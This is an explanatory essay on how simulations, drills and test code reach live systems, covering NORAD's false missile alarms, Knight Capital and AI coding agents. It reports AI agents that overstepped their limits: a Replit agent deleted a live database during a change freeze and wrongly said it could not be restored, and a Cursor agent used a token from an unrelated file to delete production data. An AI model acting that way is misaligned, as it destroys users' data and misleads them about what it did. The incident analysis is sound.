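# When simulations act on the real world: war games, tests and AI agents connected to weapons, infrastructure and money

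## What makes a simulation separate from the real world

A simulation is a model of a situation that people run to learn or train, without intending its events to happen anywhere else. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. Banks test trading programs on invented prices before risking money on them. Armed forces play war games, which are simulated conflicts where people (or, more recently, AI models) make the decisions of the opposing sides. The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses the word broadly. In an instruction on testing military equipment, DoD (2024) defines simulation as "a method for implementing a model over time" and adds that, in the broadest sense, exercises and war games also count. An older DoD glossary even includes training with real equipment, because there is no live enemy.

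A live system, which software engineers call "production", is one whose outputs move real weapons, equipment, data or money. The same software can run in a simulation one week and in a live system the next, often with no change to the code. In DoD's older glossary, the term for using a simulator that contains pieces of the operational software is "software-in-the-loop simulation". Whether a given run is harmless depends on where the inputs come from, where the outputs go, and what the people or models taking part believe is happening, so no one can tell by reading the code.

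### Inputs, outputs and beliefs

The screen in a missile-warning centre normally takes its inputs from satellites and radars. During a drill, they come from a script. The software draws the tracks the same way in both cases, since a track is only a series of positions and times. The outputs are the picture and the actions that depend on it, such as telephone calls and orders to aircrews. The drill is harmless if the staff have disconnected the lines that carry those calls and orders, or if everyone on those lines knows that it is a drill.

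Crossing the inputs with the outputs gives four combinations.

| | Outputs disconnected | Outputs connected |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated inputs** | Training simulator: a pilot on the ground fights computer-generated aircraft | The dangerous cell: an invented missile attack appears on the screens of a working warning centre |
| **Real inputs** | Shadow mode: a new trading program reads today's prices and its orders go into a log | Live operation: the same program reads today's prices and its orders go to the exchange |

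Shadow mode means running a system on real data and recording its outputs without acting on them. This tests a new program on messy, real events while its mistakes have no consequences. However, a trading program in shadow mode sends no orders to the exchange, so other traders have nothing to react to, and the log cannot show how the program would affect the market.

Engineers often keep a simulation's outputs disconnected by running it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to stop whatever runs in it from affecting anything outside. A sandbox restricts only outputs, so the data inside it may be real, and it blocks only the routes out that its builders thought to close.

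In the dangerous cell, every component can be working correctly while the software processes an attack that is not taking place and sends out an alert. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, was in roughly this position in 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on its screens as a real one. Engineers also put equipment in this cell deliberately. In a practice DoD calls "stimulation", a simulation supplies the input to a real system, such as an artificial radar echo that drives a missile's own radar. A missile on a laboratory bench can respond to the echo without flying. Connection is therefore a matter of degree, since most equipment has many outputs and whoever runs the test has to decide whether to connect each one.

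Beliefs do not appear in the table, though they can defeat the separation in any part of it. A war game on paper has no outputs in the engineering sense, yet a minister who takes its result for a forecast may move troops because of it, and then the minister is the connection. The opposite mistake is just as possible: an operator takes a real alarm for a drill and ignores it, or handles live controls with the freedom of an exercise. (For an AI model, "believes" need mean only that the model behaves as though something were true. The scheme does not depend on models having beliefs in any richer sense.)

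### Digital models, shadows and twins

Manufacturing engineers have their own vocabulary for how tightly a simulation and its object are joined. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, found researchers using "digital twin" in different ways across disciplines, and sorted the published work by level of integration into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins. The distinction turns on which way data flow without anyone carrying them. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates it with cars:

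- A **digital model** has no automatic flow in either direction. A computer-aided design drawing of a car stays as it is when the car rusts.
- A **digital shadow** has an automatic flow from the object to its digital counterpart. A dashboard display follows the car's speed and mileage, and has no effect on either.
- A **digital twin** has an automatic flow back as well, so that a change in the digital version changes the physical one.

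In the table's terms, a digital shadow has real inputs and disconnected outputs, like a program in shadow mode. A digital twin is a live system, although the word "twin" suggests a harmless copy. If an engineer uses a factory's twin to try out a fault that has not occurred, and forgets to cut the path back to the machines, the machines will respond to the simulated fault.

In practice, the label "digital twin" is a poor guide to which connections exist. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) defines a twin as able to control the physical system, and classes anything that cannot guarantee automated control as a shadow. DoD requires only that the two sides send each other updates. *On Digital Twins in Defence* (2025) requires automatic exchange both ways. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) describes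 a project on computing work spread over several facilities, and considers it "highly unlikely" on cybersecurity grounds that a twin could control the system. The project therefore settles for a one-way shadow but still calls it a twin.

Many real twins also don't strictly fit the definition because the return path runs through a person. As *Digital Twin-based Control Co-Design of Full Vehicle Active Suspensions* (2025) points out, the software often only recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. This is safer than automatic control to the extent that the person knows what the recommendation is based on, including whether the data were measured or made up. Fully automatic twins were rare when Kritzinger and colleagues surveyed the literature, and they found little written about them and more about models and shadows.

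### Exercises that mix real and simulated forces

Armed forces deliberately connect simulations to real equipment in live, virtual and constructive training. DoD defines "live" as real people operating real systems, "virtual" as real people operating simulated systems, and "constructive" as simulated people operating simulated systems. A person may order a constructive unit to move and attack, but the program calculates how fast it travels and what damage it does.

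The US Navy's Link Inject-to-Live system mixes simulated threats with real flight. A computer generates an enemy aircraft or a surface-to-air missile, and the system injects it into the weapon system of an F/A-18 fighter in flight so the crew can train against it, according to the Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy fields new training system enhancing readiness, affordability* (2023). A related system called SLATE, which the Navy tested in 2022, uses a pod on the aircraft with its own processor. It makes synthetic threats appear as moving tracks and puts their simulated weapon shots on the cockpit displays.

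These flights are no longer isolated experiments. NAVAIR counted hundreds of Link Inject-to-Live events and thousands of sorties in 2022 alone. *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test* (Singsit, September 2026) describes the first flight to link the US Air Force's new T-7A training jet with its ground-based simulators. Halldale's *F-35 Simulators Link With Six Airborne F/A-18s*, published two months later, describes a demonstration in which four F-35 simulators at a naval air station in California exchanged data in real time with six F/A-18s in the air.

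An F/A-18 in such an exercise fits more than one category in the table. Its weapon system receives simulated targets, but its controls move a real aircraft, and its weapons must not fire at anything. Safety then depends on keeping the aircraft's flight controls and weapon outputs separate, and on the pilot knowing which tracks are real. A pilot who mistakes a real aircraft for a simulated one could collide with it, while the opposite mistake spoils the lesson.

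The Navy accepts the risk partly to save money. *Navy Training* (2012), a letter to Congress from its auditors at the Government Accountability Office, named the high cost of live training among the obstacles that virtual training can ease. The NAVAIR offices that field the system project savings of millions of dollars a year, because squadrons no longer need other aircraft to play the enemy or have to travel to where those aircraft are based. Crews on an aircraft carrier can also keep practising at sea, in their own aircraft, with the displays they would use in combat.

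The argument from realism is probably the stronger one. In a panel at the Air & Space Forces Association's conference, printed in AFA's *2024 Air, Space & Cyber* (2024), Major General Gregory Kreuder said that modern fighters see and shoot too far for the training ranges. Ground simulators can supply the missing distance and enemies, but not the physical strain of flight. Dan Ourada, a former fighter pilot at the contractor Amentum, said that nobody's children had learned to ride a bike in a simulator. He also said that if an opponent uses a new tactic in Europe, his company's engineers can have allied crews flying against a simulated copy of it 48 hours later.

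Enough realism, however, removes one of the safeguards that separate an exercise from combat. Mike Manazir, a Boeing vice president and retired rear admiral who spoke on the panel, recalled the novel *Ender's Game*, whose young hero wins what he thinks is a training battle and then learns that it was real. "That's what we want," Manazir said. He meant that practice should match war so closely that the difference is no longer noticeable, which is an understandable aim for training. But if a pilot can no longer tell an exercise from combat by looking, the separation depends entirely on how the systems are wired and on what other people have told the pilot.

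### AI agents and tool calls

A language model produces text, which does nothing by itself. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. The idea is older than today's models. DoD's earlier glossary defines an "intelligent agent" as software that carries out operations for a user with some degree of independence. A present-day agent acts on the world through tool calls, which are pieces of text that the model writes and other software carries out as actions.

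Suppose a firm asks an agent to settle a bill. The model reads the invoice and writes a line such as `pay(invoice=4471, amount=200)`. Money moves only after a separate program reads that line and instructs the bank. The program then returns "payment sent" to the model, which goes on to its next step, such as emailing the supplier. To test the agent safely, engineers replace the connection to the bank with a stand-in that returns "payment sent" and does nothing else. The model still reads the same invoice, writes the same line and receives the same answer as it would in real use.

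Whether a payment is a test or real depends only on the bank connection, which the model does not see. A pilot in a ground simulator remembers climbing into it, but an agent has only the text it is given. If that text describes an exercise while the bank connection is real, the agent has been misinformed about the most important fact, whether its payments move real money.

### How the separation fails

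Simulated data can enter a live warning centre or a market feed, where people and programs treat it as real and act on it. Test code, or a command meant for a test system, can reach a live system and send real orders. Developers can give a language model a role to play along with working tools, so that the decisions it makes in character spend real money. An AI model being tested for hacking skills can leave the practice network and attack real companies, as happened in 2026. Models can also misjudge whether a situation is real, and behave in a live system as they would in a test. When engineers move control software from a simulator to an aircraft or a vehicle, the simulator's errors carry over. War games and forecasts can affect the world without any technical connection, because leaders who treat them as advice use the results in real decisions. Where armed forces connect AI war games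 to military planning, a simulated move may be only a few steps from a real order.

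## Simulated data in live warning and market systems

A missile attack warning passes through several machines before anyone sees it. In the late 1970s, US satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Their data went to NORAD's computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which calculated what was flying where, displayed it and sent the picture to other command centres. Unless engineers have labelled it as simulated, data about an invented missile that enters near the start of this chain is processed like real data at every later step.

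Officers at other command posts could check NORAD's analysis because they also received some data directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated this arrangement for the US Senate and described it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which watch for missiles fired from submarines, reported directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that centre's backup. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two pictures of a submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers.

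### 9 November 1979

NORAD was then bringing in a new computer system, the 427M. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in it. Engineers were testing its software on the computers in the mountain. NORAD had asked for an isolated computer for such tests but did not get one for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

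The fullest official timeline comes from a memo Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. The national security adviser's military assistant forwarded it within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979). At minute zero, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. Staff in Colorado could not tell at once that the attack was false, and they began the checks their procedures required for a mass raid.

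Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites showed no matching launches and the radars showed nothing, though both were working normally. NORAD's staff began to see the inconsistencies at about the same time.

Meanwhile the Pentagon's duty director called a threat assessment conference, a telephone conference one level below the one that includes the president. Its members concluded less than six minutes after the first alarm that the attack was not real, and they did not escalate it. Brown assured Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft.

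Other aircraft did take off in response to the few minutes of simulated data. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a modified Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the Secretary of Defense aboard.

### The wrong tape, and other disputed details

According to the documents, the simulated attack came from software that was being used to test the 427M, and the National Security Archive describes its transfer to the regular display as inexplicable. Pentagon officials instead told reporters that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape into the live system by mistake. In an anniversary article, UPI (2019) still described a drill that NORAD took for a real attack. A tape may have played some part, since the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had gone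 out by mistake, but the department did not blame an operator.

Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported after four months of tests that his investigators could not reproduce the exact failure of the Message Generator Recorder, the unit involved. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had gone wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. Better labels will help if someone picks up the wrong tape, but if test data reach the live display by a path that nobody can find again, the safe course is to stop testing on the live machines. NORAD later built a separate test facility for that reason.

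In *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a US military public affairs office, Smith gives a simpler explanation, that the testers meant to use an offline backup but ran the scenario on the operational system. Smith also writes that the command centres notified the president and that Soviet forces responded in kind. The claim about the president is wrong. Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. A White House official, David Aaron, called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, did complain of "tremendous danger" in a message that Vance (1979), then Secretary of State, passed to Carter, but he cited only reports of the incident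 and mentioned no Soviet alert.

Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Brown's "over 200" covers only those launched from submarines, so it doesn't conflict with the 1,400 ballistic missiles in a later National Security Archive headline. According to that headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD judged at eight minutes that there was no attack. The conference may have reached its conclusion at six minutes and NORAD its formal assessment at eight, though that is a guess.

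The most famous detail of the November 1979 false alarm may come from a different night. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called back to raise the number to 2,200, then called a third time, one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November 1979. But the hour and the numbers fit better with 3 June 1980, when a failed computer chip, with no simulation involved, put false launches on screens at about 2:26 a.m. by turning zeros into twos. Odom monitored the Pentagon's conference call that night. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) also describes a "chilling" call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, after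 a radar wrongly reported a missile heading for the sea off Oregon. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and one of them may have merged two nights.

If the call was made in June, the Pentagon's public statement in November that the alert was not urgent enough to notify top leaders looks less misleading than the Archive thought in 2012. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarises the press report of that statement.

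### Two more errors in March 1980

Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a repeat impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data went out as real data twice in two days, by other routes.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), engineers were checking a new PAVE PAWS radar on the west coast on 5 March, before it entered service. They ran two simulations without trouble, then started a third tape. The radar's computer "correlated" one simulated target as a real one. Correlation is the step in which software decides which object a detection belongs to. The computer passed the target to NORAD as real, and NORAD convened its lowest-level conference about a minute after the third tape had started.

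The next day's test involved a satellite ground station in Australia. Someone set a switch to the wrong position, and the station transmitted its test data as real. NORAD convened a conference four minutes later. According to the Joint Chiefs' memo, the operator in Australia set the switch incorrectly, but according to a Pentagon memo written the same day, a controller in the United States gave the wrong order.

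No forces moved on either day. A general monitored each test. Before the satellite test, NORAD also gave all the participants 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights in its command centre and opened a telephone line to everyone taking part. The technical separation failed, but the officers' knowledge that they were in a test made up for it. The staff at the display in November had been given no such warning.

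### Why a mass raid on one display was probably false

An unexpected mass raid on a warning screen is what stray test data would look like, because people who write test scenarios like to load the system heavily. It also looks more convincing than a single track, because sensors often pick up things, such as sunlit clouds, that resemble one missile but not 1,400. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that officers called in the eighteen months to June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America.

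How much should an officer believe one display? The answer depends on how often real attacks and false displays occur, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is an attack ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an all-out surprise attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. A real attack would appear on NORAD's display 99 times in 100, and stray test data or a fault puts a false mass raid there on one day in a thousand. A mass raid on the display is then strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a real attack by 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001), but it raises them only from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Over a million such days, the display would show about one real raid and a thousand false ones.

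The officer now checks the satellites. Suppose they would miss a real mass attack one time in a hundred, and would falsely show one at the same moment as the display one time in ten thousand. If they show nothing, the odds of an attack fall a hundredfold. If they also show the raid, the odds rise 9,900-fold. The table gives the results for an ordinary day and for a day in a severe crisis, when the chance of attack before any alarm is one in a thousand.

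| What the officer sees (invented numbers) | Odds of a real attack, ordinary day | Odds of a real attack, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Raid on NORAD's display | 1 to 1,000 | about even |
| The same raid on copies of that display | 1 to 1,000 | about even |
| Raid on the display, nothing from the satellites | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Raid on the display and from the satellites | 10 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |

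In 1979 the false attack appeared on screens in Colorado, Nebraska and Washington at once. The matching screens added no evidence that the raid was real, because they were copies that would have shown it either way, but three command posts seeing the same thing could easily have felt like confirmation. The satellite and radar data were much better evidence because they reached SAC and the Pentagon without going through the computer that held the test scenario.

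A second sensor deserves this much weight only if the error on the display cannot also affect it. That condition failed in the satellite test of 6 March 1980, when the false data came from the satellites' own ground station. An officer who checked the satellite feed for independent confirmation would have seen the same test data.

The crisis column assumes that the machines are as reliable as on any other day and that only the officer's prior expectation has changed. One false display now makes war as likely as not. Even at odds of 1 to 1,000, the consequences of missing a real attack are so grave that some response is sensible, such as starting engines or getting a command aircraft into the air, provided that the other side does not read these precautions as preparations for a first strike.

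### Test prices and drill messages

In finance, test data can be mistaken for real data when the company receiving it drops the label that marks it as a test. On the evening of 3 July 2017, several financial websites showed Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and many other shares listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange at exactly $123.47. Amazon had closed at about $954, so it appeared to have lost 87 per cent of its value, while Microsoft appeared to have gained about 80 per cent. Nasdaq said that its data feed had carried test prices that evening as part of a normal procedure, and that some outside companies had wrongly passed them on. The exchange had closed early for the Independence Day holiday. It told recipients to treat everything sent after 5:16 p.m. as test data and delete it.

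Hardly anyone could have acted on the prices, because trading had finished for the day. A person who saw a dozen unrelated companies at the same price would also have known that something was wrong, much as the officers did in 1979. A trading program that checks one share at a time could not have detected that pattern and would need another rule, such as rejecting prices that arrive after the close or differ too much from the last trade.

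On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a drill whose own message wrongly labelled it as real. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, described the events in two reports that year. At about 8:05 a.m., a supervisor at the agency began the unannounced drill by telephoning the incoming shift and pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command. The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but in between departed from the drill script and used the wording for a real missile alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill".

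The officer at the alert terminal later said that he had heard that sentence but missed the word "exercise". His colleagues, listening to the same call on a speakerphone, had heard the word and knew this was a drill. He chose the live alert from a menu. The software showed the same confirmation prompt that it used for tests, and he clicked yes. At 8:07, people across Hawaii received a phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should take shelter. The agency confirmed with Pacific Command within minutes that there was no missile, but it had not prepared a correction and took 38 minutes to send a second alert stating that the first was false.

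The officer was the connection between the recording and the alert. He heard the recording over a telephone and selected the alert that the terminal sent, so no simulated data crossed a technical boundary. The confirmation prompt could not help because it checked only his intention, and he meant to send the alert. A check against the outside world, such as a call back to Pacific Command, would have caught the error, and a second officer who had heard the recording correctly might have caught it too.

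### Taking the real thing for an exercise

The opposite mistake, treating a real event as part of a drill, leaves fewer traces because the result is delay. On the morning of 11 September 2001, NORAD was running Vigilant Guardian, an exercise based on an imagined attack by Russian bombers. At 8:38 a.m., air traffic controllers in Boston telephoned the air-defence sector in Rome, New York, to report a hijacked airliner heading for New York City and ask for fighters. On the recording published in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the first response was "Is this real-world or exercise?" The controller answered that it was not an exercise or a test.

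The question was reasonable because the exercise plan for that day included a simulated hijacking. The sector's mission commander, Major Kevin Nasypany, later told the journalist Michael Bronner that he first thought somebody had started it early. By the reasoning in the table, a scheduled fake hijacking makes any report of a hijacking more likely to be fake. The staff asked the only party who could know and got an answer within seconds.

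The Commission examined whether the exercise had slowed the military response and concluded that, if anything, the extra staff on duty for it had sped the response up. NORAD's commander, General Ralph Eberhart, told the Commission that adjusting from the exercise to the real situation took about 30 seconds. The sector had nine minutes' notice before the first aircraft struck the World Trade Center, and late information from civilian controllers delayed it far more than the exercise did. The case is still a warning that exercises that copy the most likely emergencies, though the most useful for training, also give staff the most reason to doubt a real call.

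### Harold Brown's "human safeguards" and Scott Sagan's reply

Brown found the November 1979 alarm reassuring. He told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed" because people could override the computers' mistakes. After the chip failure the following June, he went further in a memo that Time later quoted, promising "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater mostly agreed, finding that the machines had produced false data in June and that people had judged the data correctly.

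Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, disputed this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow had published in 1984. Perrow argued that some systems have so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee all the ways they may affect one another. If a fault in such a system also spreads too fast for anyone to step in, he said, serious accidents will happen sooner or later, however careful the staff. The 427M fits this description rather well, because test software reached the live display by a route that investigators could not reproduce, and the system automatically sent the result to three countries.

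Sagan also argued that officials who must defend a system's reputation prefer to blame small causes, such as a cheap chip or a man with the wrong tape, because these protect the design from criticism. As a result, they learn less than they should. The tape story supports him, and so does the history of the separate test computer, which NORAD had requested before the alarm but got only afterwards. The State Department also told NATO that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that this was untrue.

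His most worrying argument is that the test scenario could have appeared during a real Soviet missile test or at a moment of high tension. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* makes the same point about radars that detect unrelated launches. Something like this nearly happened. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that on 14 March 1980, eight days after the error in Australia, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers needed five minutes to establish that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the false mass raid had been on the display that night, the sensors would have been detecting real missiles at the same time.

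A weakness of normal-accident theory is that it predicts an accident eventually but gives no rate, so years without one cannot refute it. A false alarm that officers catch can be read as a success, in support of Brown, or as a warning, in support of Sagan. The record supports Brown's narrower claim, because in every documented case the staff found the error within minutes, before anyone moved towards using nuclear weapons. But it cannot support "no chance", because the officers of 1979 judged well with working sensors to consult and no crisis to make an attack plausible, and neither is a human safeguard. In Hawaii, the person deciding whether to send an alert had only the recording to go on, and he sent it.

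Repeated false alarms can also weaken human judgement. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion in the command posts in June 1980 even after officers had decided the data were false. They asked whether those officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

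## Test code and test commands acting on live systems

The officers who saw the false attack in 1979 had a few minutes to check it before anyone could do something irreversible. Software that sends orders straight to a stock exchange, or commands straight to a database, leaves no time for such a check. In most of the cases below, the inputs were genuine, such as customers' orders or a developer's request, but the outputs were at fault because code or commands that people meant only for testing, or had stopped using, could still affect real money or real data.

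### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS had a function called Power Peg, in which a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

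In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that tells the router which function to run. Reusing the flag was safe only if the old code was gone from all eight SMARS servers. A technician copied the new code to the servers in stages from 27 July but missed one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

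When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced some four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

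Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible first step when software fails, but here it restored the dangerous version. Orders still arriving with the flag set now started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, its system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

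Knight is better understood as a case of retired code than of test code. Many retellings describe Power Peg as a test program that someone left on the live servers, but the SEC's order does not support this. It describes a function that Knight "had discontinued using many years earlier" and that counted executed shares against a parent order, which sounds like ordinary trading. The order does not explain what Power Peg was for, so some version of the test-program story could still be true.

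Ten months earlier, in October 2011, Knight did have an accident with test data. It had used the data in a weekend disaster recovery rehearsal, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data on Monday morning to generate automatic price quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that specific problem without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

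### What a stop after two minutes would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million.

The even rate probably overstates the early losses. Only one server was faulty at first, and Knight lost money partly because its own trades moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than ten per cent. Suppose that the loss on each share grows in proportion to the number of unwanted shares. The total loss then grows with the square of the time:

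loss after two minutes = $460 million × (2 ÷ 45)² ≈ $0.9 million

The true figure may be between $1 million and $20 million, so on either assumption a two-minute stop would have prevented at least 95 per cent of the loss.

Knight's staff were badly placed to react that fast. Senior employees saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but nothing in the system stopped orders when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within seconds, even if one server began at an eighth of that pace. An automatic stop at $2 million might also have interrupted normal business, because the account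 held other kinds of positions. But an automatic stop at a hundred times that amount would still have halted the router within minutes.

Knight later paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule on brokers' access to markets, as the SEC (2013) announced.

### Test orders in CME's live markets, September 2010

Actual test orders reached a live market two years before Knight's failure. On 13 September 2010, CME Group, which runs futures exchanges in Chicago, placed test orders in its active energy and metals markets for six minutes. It had meant to send them to a separate quality-check environment. Finextra's *Confusion reigns as CME mistakenly places test orders on live markets* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of about 30,000 orders, or 5,000 a minute.

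On a live exchange, anyone may accept an order, and other traders cannot tell that it was sent as a test. It is unclear how much harm CME's test orders did. *CME mistakenly places test orders for trading* (Weitzman and Meyer, 2010) reported that CME saw no effect on prices, but that futures brokers had noticed anomalies. CME would not disclose how many of the orders had led to trades, and did not explain in its public statement how they had reached the live market.

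### Replit, July 2025

Software developers usually keep at least two copies of a database. Customers use the production copy, and developers test changes on a development or "staging" copy, where a mistake destroys nothing of value. Developers can safely give an AI coding agent a lot of freedom on the second copy, as long as it is actually separate from the production copy.

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. After nine days the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr admits in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* that it never imagined the preview and live versions would share a single database.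 The connection the agent used for development also gave it access to the live records, so it did not have to find a password or get round a barrier to delete them.

The agent later wrote that it had run the command `npm run db:push`, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. Such commands typically change a database's structure to match the program under development, which is routine on a test copy. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is weak evidence of why it ran the command, since a language model can produce a plausible motive for almost any action when a user asks for one.

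Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but they may not all have been about the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin mentions the eleven warnings after a different complaint, that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin had to start it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases.

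The change caused a labelling problem. In a thread on Replit's forum, *Development Database?*, a user reported that the heading "Development Database" had appeared above real customers' live data. Another user replied that Replit had so far changed only the display and would separate the databases later. Until then, anyone who trusted the heading might have treated customers' records as disposable. Replit's separation of databases also does not cover every app. Replit's help page *Development and production* warns that an app may be using a different database if its owner has added a connection to one.

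### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

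The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an access token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It used the token to send a command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. The volume, which was deleted in nine seconds, held the production database and its most recent backups.

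Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data. He blamed Railway for giving every token full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project and environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token reached everything in the account.

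Railway already gave people 48 hours to change their mind after deleting a volume on its website, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same instruction directly. Railway has since added the delay to instructions sent directly by programs.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". Like the Replit agent's account of panic, this explanation came after the event and in answer to an accusing question. The rest of the story does not depend on it, because Railway published the same command and confirmed how the agent got the token.

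At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup, and he spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane had already waited more than 30 hours to learn whether the data could be recovered.

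### Labels and missing permissions

A label tells a person or program that something is a test. A missing permission makes the harmful action fail whatever anyone believes.

| Case | What joined test or retired code to the live system | Would a label have stopped it? | Would a missing permission have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
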